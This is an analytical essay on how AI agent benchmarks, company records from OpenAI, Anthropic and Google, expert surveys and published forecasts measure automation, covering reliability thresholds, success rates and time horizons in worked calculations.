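Most of these figures describe the quality of a single attempt. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index, told *Human Resources Director* that "the keyword is reliability", meaning that agents complete parts of a project but seldom all of it. That weakness is different from inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same project, which the index cannot measure because its three graders all judge the same deliverable.

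Sun and colleagues ran some agents three times to estimate how much the average score varies between runs. For Codex on the easiest tier, it varied by about two percentage points. An average over 67 tasks can be that steady even if an agent passes different tasks each time, because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others.

GDPval's three attempts could show which tasks a model wins every time, but the headline figure pools them. This matters for the paper's estimate of the time AI saves. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the work whenever GPT-5 loses, the expected time is

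$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - 0.39) \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

where 4.5 minutes is roughly the time GPT-5 takes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working alone, although GPT-5 itself is 90 times faster than the expert. Halving the time would take a win rate of about 78%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the gain from letting the expert ask again after a bad result. With unlimited retries, the work goes 1.39 times faster, assuming every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success. Under that assumption, a single retry would cut the expected time to about 333 minutes. But if GPT-5 behaved like the patchy system and always won on the same 39% of tasks, the expected time would rise to about 429 minutes, longer than doing the work without AI. In practice an expert would improve the prompt between attempts, which they give as a reason why their formula understates the time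 saved.

Some tests publish results from repeated attempts, including CoworkerBench, the office-work test with three attempts per task, and *APEX-Agents* (2026). *APEX-Agents* has 480 tasks by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, which take a professional one to two hours on average. Its headline chart shows the pass rate on a single attempt. According to *ShellBench* (2026), which compares several such tests, *APEX-Agents* also reports Pass^8, which conventionally means passing all of eight attempts. Even an agent with a 90% chance of passing each task on each attempt would pass all eight attempts on only 43% of tasks.

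### Objections to the tests

Some of the tasks were hard by design. The Berkeley researchers reserve their top tier for workflows on which most agents score zero, so the overall pass rate depends on how many such tasks they include. Codex passed 38.1% of tasks in the easiest tier and none in the hardest. Yiyou Sun, one of the lead researchers, told reporters that the team built the exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Hard tasks are a fair way to check that claim, since a modest number of clear failures is enough to refute it, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of work AI can do.

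Mazeika and colleagues answer this objection for the index by noting that its projects take people about as long as a random sample of jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. They also excluded work that would probably have been harder for AI, including anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval likewise leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, private software or conversations with colleagues, so in this respect both tests are easier than the jobs.

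Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing their fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET. They argue that tests should concentrate on fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a top model. GDPx may well be better for tracking the strongest models. But a pass rate on those fields would be little help in estimating the share of all work that AI can do, which most automation estimates try to measure.

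Graders also disagree. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and new experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses reversed nearly a quarter of them. They would presumably have reversed some of its wins too. The blinding was also imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude tended to write in the first person.

Agreement on the Remote Labor Index is much higher, at 94.4%. But nearly every deliverable fails, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% would agree about 94% of the time. The high figure is therefore weak evidence that graders agree on the few borderline cases that decide an agent's score. Mazeika and colleagues use a majority vote of three graders to reduce the effect of disagreements, and they expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and its flaws become harder to find. Their graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each deliverable,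 which is enough to notice a missing file but perhaps not a subtle error in a set of building plans.

Scripts, as in the Berkeley test, grade the same work the same way every time. To get this consistency, the researchers reject any task whose result a script or a few narrow questions cannot check, which excludes much of the open-ended work on which Epoch's models did worst.

The objection that people also fail applies to these tests as well as to time horizons. The index counts the freelancer's deliverable as a success by definition, so it doesn't estimate how often a second freelancer with the same brief would satisfy the client. Epoch's standard has a similar problem, because "rejected or revised" covers minor corrections, and managers often send back employees' drafts. Epoch replies that it judges AI by the standards it applies to its staff. But an employee can ask a question halfway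 through or fix a draft after comments, and the models could do neither.

GDPval deals with this objection best, because its score compares the AI directly with a person whose work may also be flawed. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved assume the human's work is always good enough and needs no review, which makes AI look worse. The estimates also favor AI by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. To include it, the researchers would need to know how often people make such mistakes on the same tasks, which they did not measure.

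## Records of AI at work inside companies

Researchers tend to test AI on tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. A company's records show how AI does on the work its staff actually give it, including vague requests and tasks that turn out to be harder than expected. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence of this kind.

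Company records have a bias that tests don't have, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. They usually choose after some experience of what it does well, and their choices change as the models improve.

### How OpenAI counts a success

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, which write and run code on their own. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

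OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the success rate in either direction. For example, if a fifth of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be from 37% to 57%. The classifier can also make mistakes. OpenAI says success rates of this kind are complex to develop and validate.

A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

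Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). At a reliability threshold of 50%, monitoring counts as work that AI can do and writing inference code does not, while at 80% neither counts.

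"Without intervention" is a strict rule that reporters have sometimes overlooked. Udinmwen's TechRadar article *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (2026) states in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That 75% probably includes some tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on at least 70% of those tasks when help was allowed, compared with 35% unaided.

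### How the choice of tasks changes the success rate

The overall success rate is an average over the kinds of work that people delegate. If $s_k$ is the share of delegated tasks that are of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the success rate on that kind, then

$$P = \sum_k s_k\, p_k .$$

$P$ can therefore rise because the agents improve or because people delegate more of the tasks that agents already do well. Suppose all delegated tasks were either monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, or inference code, with 25%. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents did not improve. That rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI measured on tasks of two to four hours.

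The real change was surely less extreme, but the mix of tasks shifted in that direction. OpenAI's use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help grew notably between January and August. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be attributed to improved capability alone. Re-running March's requests with October's agents would separate the two effects.

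Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and people delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, so the overall success rate is 60%. If the agents improve to 80% and 30%, but people now delegate three hard tasks for every two easy ones, the overall rate falls to 50%. OpenAI's staff seem to be delegating harder work. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a move from short chats to long delegated tasks and reports that the company's researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

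The 46% is also a share of delegated tasks, not of all research tasks. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all tasks of that length unaided. The work that people keep is probably harder for AI on average. High-level planning, for example, accounts for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

OpenAI's researchers also use far more AI than most employees. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A firm with a smaller budget might see lower success rates on the same tasks.

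Even at these success rates, the researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Failed attempts may do these teams little harm, since they can run several agents at once and discard what doesn't work.

### What success rate a "research intern" has

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement gives no success rate for tasks of that length.

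The November figures allow a rough estimate of the slope and 50% horizon of the logistic curve that METR uses for its time horizons. The estimate assigns each group of tasks the length at its geometric middle, 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other. These two lengths and their success rates are enough to determine the curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
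| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On the October curve, agents would finish a three-day task (24 working hours) without help about 17% of the time. The "intern" sometimes succeeds at such tasks alone and more often with guidance, which is consistent with OpenAI's definition, but an employer who read the announcement as a promise of dependable work on three-day projects would be mistaken. The estimate covers all delegated tasks, and the success rate on well-defined ones may be higher.

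The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend would predict. The curves in the table are weak support for that claim, because both 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Changing the success rate on the longer tasks by two percentage points in either direction gives estimates of 10 to 24 minutes for October and 6 to 22 minutes for March, so the 80% horizon could have quadrupled or even shrunk.

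### Why benchmark horizons are longer than company ones

Naam's 133-fold ratio compares OpenAI's internal data with an estimate for the strongest model that existed on 1 September. In Naam's fairer comparison, which matches the models, the benchmark-based horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. If both comparisons use the same internal estimate of 12 minutes, the matched benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours, and the remaining factor of four comes from using a benchmark estimate for a stronger model than OpenAI's staff used.

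The Google figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google published in October. Google's separate safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Because the two companies have different staff and models, their agreement makes it less likely that the gap comes from an oddity in OpenAI's data.

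Naam lists three objections to the argument: the index may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

Naam's benchmark horizons are conversions from Epoch AI's index, which does not change at the same rate as METR's measurements. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, criticizes an earlier conversion by Naam, noting that one score on the graph did not match the public number, though most of the others did.

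The index may have made the gap look somewhat larger or smaller, but it did not create it. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in March, was a little over an hour, already six times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, which came from later models. If the reported work-week horizon of GPT-6 Astra is at 50% success, its 80% horizon is between four and eight hours, or 20 to 40 times OpenAI's figure.

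Anthropic has published no comparable success rates by task length, so its agents could be much more reliable at work than OpenAI's or Google's. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

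If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, but not the 33-fold ratio, which compares the benchmark performance of OpenAI's models with their results inside OpenAI. If horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months for its internal horizon to be 33 times OpenAI's. The two companies' best models are much closer than that on public benchmarks.

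**Impossible tasks.** Employees sometimes ask for things that no agent could deliver, because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. METR's task designers try to remove such tasks. If a fraction $u$ of requests is impossible, the measured success rate is $(1-u)$ times the rate on the possible ones. Dividing OpenAI's October rates by $1-u$ and refitting the curve gives these horizons:

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
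|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |
| 50% | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours |

If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 times longer and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Even if half were impossible, the horizon would still be shorter than 6.6 hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those can be impossible. Impossible requests therefore account for a good part of the gap but probably not most of it.

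The treatment of interventions may matter more than any of these. Agents in METR's tests get no help, while a researcher at OpenAI can interrupt at any time. A single interruption keeps a task out of the 46%, whether it rescued an agent that was going to fail, was unnecessary, or happened because the researcher changed the goal. If every assisted success counted, and the September share of interventions still applied, agents would succeed on about 70% of tasks of four to eight hours. With the October slope, that gives an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, more than a third of the benchmark figure. The 80% horizon comparable to METR's lies somewhere between 16 minutes and two and a half hours, and OpenAI's published numbers aren't enough to narrow the range. Naam's 33-fold ratio is therefore closer to an upper limit on the matched gap than to a central estimate.

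METR accepts that benchmark results overstate performance on messier work. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it, and the full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The gap also affects forecasts. Naam calculates that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which extends METR's trend, are more than 100 times as long as those inside either company.

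### Records of use

Most companies that publish records measure how much people use AI, without measuring whether it succeeded. Anthropic's measure of its own research combines the two. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

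Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work and can include tasks that a person supervised and partly did. OpenAI's is a success rate on the tasks that people delegated, and a task counts as a success only if nobody intervened. A company could score high on one measure and low on the other.

The best evidence on AI use across the whole economy comes from a survey by Bick and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked a nationally representative sample of US workers for their occupations and showed each worker the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for that occupation. Workers marked the activities they regularly did, then the ones for which they had used generative AI. The result is an adoption rate for each task,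 which is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it.

They then checked how well four sets of exposure scores, including a version of the one by Eloundou and colleagues, predicted adoption. Depending on the score, exposure accounts for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations and between 7% and 44% across tasks, so even the best score leaves about half of the variation unexplained. These ranges correspond to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.7. Three of the four scores date from before ChatGPT, so weak predictions may partly reflect outdated ideas of what AI would be good at.

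Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores predict, and Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy hold them back. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted, perhaps because they face fewer barriers and gain more from extra output. Adoption is lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of these tasks concern care or safety, where liability may limit the use of AI. Low adoption there could mean that AI is not reliable enough or that nobody is allowed to try it, and the survey data don't show which.

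Chat logs are a common alternative to surveys but give quite different results. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the companies assign chats to tasks. A classifier has the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so it tends to choose a generic task. A lawyer who polishes a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier labels the chat as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT chats were assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

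This problem also affects Anthropic's estimate that Claude's observed use covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, because chats filed under the wrong task add coverage in one place and remove it in another. The estimate also needs an adjustment for failures, since a task counts whether or not Claude did it well. The simplest adjustment multiplies the coverage of each task by the success rate on it:

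$$C_{\text{adj}} = \sum_i w_i\, u_i\, p_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the task's weight, $u_i$ is 1 if people use Claude for it and 0 if they don't, and $p_i$ is the success rate. If Claude succeeded on 60% of attempts at every covered task, the 33% would fall to about 20%. With the 46% that OpenAI measured on tasks of two to four hours, it would fall to 15%.

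## Expert surveys and published forecasts of automation

Company records describe what AI did in recent months. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do whole occupations, or most paid work, have to come from expert surveys, consultancy reports, economic models or scenarios. Each of these needs a definition of "automated", which plays the same part as the reliability threshold in a test. Forecasters usually define it in words and rarely as a success rate, and a change of wording can move the forecast date by decades.

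### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts runs a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Randomly chosen groups got different questions about when AI would outperform people at everything.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning unaided machines could do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table gives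 the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation. Yet the dates by which surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of each were 69 years apart in 2023 and 104 years apart in 2022.

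Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions drew different answers. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the occupation question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. These earlier questions are a plausible cause, because "every task" includes the hardest job in the economy but doesn't prompt people to picture it. Some respondents to the occupation question may also have been thinking about adoption, although the survey told them not to.

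In the journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also asked researchers how far their field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gives a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation.

Neither definition states a success rate, but "better than human workers" implies one. If people succeed at task $i$ with frequency $h_i$, and "better" means succeeding more often, the machine's success rate $p_i$ must exceed $h_i$ on every task, so the threshold varies by task. A machine could meet it while failing at most of its sales pitches, if salespeople fail at most of theirs, but it would have to make fewer dispensing errors than pharmacists. "Unaided" makes the standard stricter because nobody checks the output. "Better" could also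 refer to average quality, in which case a system whose work is excellent on average but, in rare cases, disastrous would qualify. The survey does not specify which meaning applies.

Some of the survey's 39 narrower milestones are more precise. One requires AI to beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least 50% of the time, which is a success rate. Another requires it to outperform novices on 50% of Atari games, which is a task share. A third requires it to prove publishable theorems "routinely". Another requires it to solve just one problem from a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The milestone for building a payment website from scratch doesn't specify how many attempts may fail.

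Forecasts depend on the format of the question as well as the end point. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of automation would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of automation by fixed future years. For the question about every task, the first format put the 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

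Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, point out that an earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human, an easier end point that should produce earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but attaches this older definition to the question about tasks. This makes the gap look like the ordinary result of an easier end point, when it is puzzling because the two end points are almost equally demanding.

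AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the answers to both questions. This is reasonable if both questions describe the same event and the answers differ only because of the wording. If respondents had a different standard in mind for each question, the combined date doesn't forecast when either standard will be met.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". The dates from the 2023 survey are probably later than those experts would give now. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact, though impact is not the same as automation.

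### What experts thought AI could already do

Experts asked about current technology do not have to predict progress, but they still need a threshold for what counts as automatable. For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), Duckworth, Graham and Osborne asked 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and AI whether existing technology could automate the most important tasks of 70 occupations. The specialists gave 4,599 ratings on a four-level scale: not automatable, mostly not automatable, "could be mostly automated today (human still needed)", and completely automatable.

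Level 3 could describe an AI system that does most of the steps and leaves the rest to a person, one that handles most cases correctly, or one that handles nearly all cases correctly but needs supervision in case it fails. These imply quite different success rates.

Duckworth and colleagues then trained a statistical model to extend the ratings to 2,067 work activities, using the skills, knowledge and abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. The average score was 2.65. Weighted by employment, eight times as much work fell between "mostly" and "completely" automatable as between "mostly not" and "not at all". The model's predictions came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time. Predicting the average for every activity would have come that close 57.5% of the time, so the occupational data added little.

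In 2019, air traffic controllers scored 2.93, almost exactly "could be mostly automated today". That may fairly describe how much of the work software could handle on an ordinary day. The jobs still existed because airports would tolerate very few failures, which the score does not measure.

The 2018 conference poll in which respondents thought about a fifth of paid tasks were automatable has the same gap. It also shows how much forecast times depend on the share of tasks to be automated. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a median forecast of a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the share by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

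The poll's median respondent also expected 40% of tasks to be automatable by 2023. Nobody can say whether that forecast was right. The exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues date from 2023 but don't measure how often AI succeeded.

For the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, 12 computer scientists rated AI in July 2022 on 13 specific tasks from German and US tests that certify workers, including dental assistants, cosmetologists and product designers. The question was "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?", with answers from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 50% ("Maybe") to 100%.

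This scale resembles a success rate but measures the expert's confidence, and its middle is as ambiguous as that of the ILO's slider. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% by task and from 30% to 73% by expert. Under a majority rule, the experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and they split on the other four.

Most tasks with short descriptions scored higher than those with long ones. Experts had 35% confidence that AI could give a manicure, which the materials described briefly, and 19% confidence that it could do a chemical hair wave, which the materials described in detail. The manicure may be easier and safer, but the OECD also suggests that a short description can leave out the hard parts. O\*NET's one-line task statements, which many exposure ratings depend on, are even shorter.

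### McKinsey's technical potential

In September 2022, the OECD ran a second study using a McKinsey framework that splits work into 18 capabilities, each with defined levels of performance. Experts had to judge which level AI had reached and which level each task needed. They found the categories unclear and the scales ambiguous, particularly about what "human-level" meant.

McKinsey uses the framework to estimate "technical automation potential", the share of working time spent on activities that existing technology could perform if firms adapted it to them. The estimate leaves out cost, regulation and whether anyone would adopt the technology. An activity counts if the technology reaches the required level in every capability the activity needs. The scales use a median human performer and one in the top quarter as benchmarks.

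"Median human performance" is a quality bar that half of all human outputs fall below by definition. An AI system can therefore perform at the median with a success rate of only 50% against that bar. A buyer who hears that AI performs at human level may expect a much higher success rate.

Rating capabilities one by one can hide further failures. Suppose an activity needs five capabilities, and the system delivers each at the required level 90% of the time, independently of the others. A rater might approve every capability, but the system would get the whole activity right only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

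Outsiders can't check which success rate McKinsey's raters had in mind. Epoch AI notes that the ratings are proprietary and that McKinsey does not report them by occupation. Duckworth and colleagues call the 2017 method "unclear" and say the number of experts behind it is unknown. McKinsey's 2025 estimate, from the same line of work, is that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. It may be a sensible ranking of activities turned into hours, but without a success rate it can't be compared with any of the test results above. It is also not a forecast of lost jobs, and people repeating it can easily leave out "in theory".

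### Acemoglu's 4.6%

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), partly by asking which tasks firms would find it profitable to automate. He started from exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which give about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He multiplied this by 23%, the share of exposed work that was worth automating according to the MIT study of computer vision mentioned earlier:

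$$0.20 \times 0.23 = 0.046$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years. He then applied an average labour cost saving of 27%, taken from experiments on writing and customer support. That comes to about 14% of the total cost of those tasks, which gives a productivity rise of about 0.66% over the decade.

The two factors in the 4.6% account for reliability very differently. For the 23%, MIT researchers estimated how accurate a vision system had to be at each task and what a system that accurate would cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which uses the same list of vision tasks, shows how this works. It surveyed people familiar with the occupations about the accuracy each task requires and the accuracy of random guessing. A formula converts their answers into the prediction error a model is allowed, and then into the model's size and cost.

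The 20% figure has no such step. The best-known exposure labels count a task if the system at least halves the time it takes. Under that rule, a system that takes a tenth of the usual time to run and check needs a success rate of about 60%. The same simple model turns Acemoglu's 27% saving into a success rate of 37%. He therefore counts tasks by a rule that requires a saving of at least 50%, but assumes they save only about half that much. This is a sensible correction, since Eloundou and colleagues also expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. The experiments already include the time workers spent fixing bad output, so failures lower the 27% without removing any task from the 4.6%.

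The calculation multiplies its factors, so an error in the first changes the result proportionally. Using the 15% of tasks that human raters thought a chatbot alone could speed up would give 3.5%, and using the 47% that includes imagined software would give 10.8%. These shares are weighted differently from Acemoglu's 20%, but they show how much the result can depend on whether imagined software is counted. Applying a strict reliability threshold to the first factor while keeping the 23% would exclude some tasks twice, because the 23% already leaves out tasks for which an accurate enough system costs too much.

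Acemoglu addresses reliability most directly by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. A task is easy to learn when success is observable and follows simply from the action taken, as in boiling an egg. It is hard when the right action depends on context and AI has no clear measure of success to learn from, as in finding the cause of a persistent cough. He expects smaller gains on hard tasks, which lowers the ten-year estimate from 0.66% to 0.53%.

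This discount reduces the saving on hard tasks but still counts them in the 4.6%. Under a threshold, if AI failed too often at diagnosing coughs for a clinic to rely on it, the saving there would be zero, or negative once someone paid for a missed diagnosis. However, his 4.6% could easily be too low for language models, because the 23% reflects the price of purpose-built vision systems.

### When a coder counts as automated

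Forecasts built on time horizons look more precise, because each horizon is defined at a particular success rate. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its main milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. It supports its dates by projecting that by March 2027 AI could reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

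That sets both a rate and a length, and each can move the date. Suppose the best systems now have a 50% horizon of one work week, as reports on GPT-6 Astra suggest, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. With the slope that fits Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long. The months needed to reach a given requirement are then 3.6 times the number of doublings:

| Task length required | At 50% success | At 80% success |
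|---|---|---|
| One work month | 7 months | 19 months |
| One work year | 20 months | 32 months |
| Ten work years | 32 months | 44 months |

Making the task ten times longer delays the date by a year, as much as the stricter success rate does. If Naam is right that horizons at work are about 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, reaching the same requirement at work would take another 18 months. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, every wait in the table would nearly double.

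The scenario's date for year-long tasks is much earlier than the table's because it assumed that the trend would speed up. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only

$$3.6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{3.6}{1-0.9} = 36 \text{ months},$$

and any finite requirement arrives sooner than that. Ten-year tasks at 80% would take 26 months instead of 44. The choice of threshold therefore matters less the more strongly one believes in acceleration, and a forecaster can offset a demanding threshold by assuming a slightly faster speed-up.

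AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor from the group behind the scenario, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. Its results depend heavily on the same acceleration. One user who made horizons grow at a constant rate with training compute did not get an automated coder until 2042. Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028.

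The newer model also replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition contains no success rate or task length, which is an improvement in one way, because the company's preference already accounts for the cost of failures and checking. Agents could fail most of their attempts at some tasks and still qualify, provided that other agents caught the failures cheaply.

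The price is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calls this a huge weakness of the method and doubts whether any finite horizon would do. It now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

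$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_0-1},$$

where $U_0$ is the uplift today and $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median inputs are 2, 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or spring 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the figure from the full model, adds less than four months.

Today's uplift is the less certain input. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4. The wait is 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

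An uplift requirement also implies a minimum success rate. In the earlier simple model, the share of time saved is the success rate minus the share of time spent on running and checking. A twentyfold uplift means saving 95% of the time, so the success rate would have to exceed 95% even if checking took no time, and checking would have to take less than 5% of the time a task used to take. Quick repairs and automatic retries would relax both limits. Still, the end point Kokotajlo chose requires far more reliability than an 80% horizon does.

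The update's third method anchors the model on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates for the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project finds encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. As a separate check, the project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

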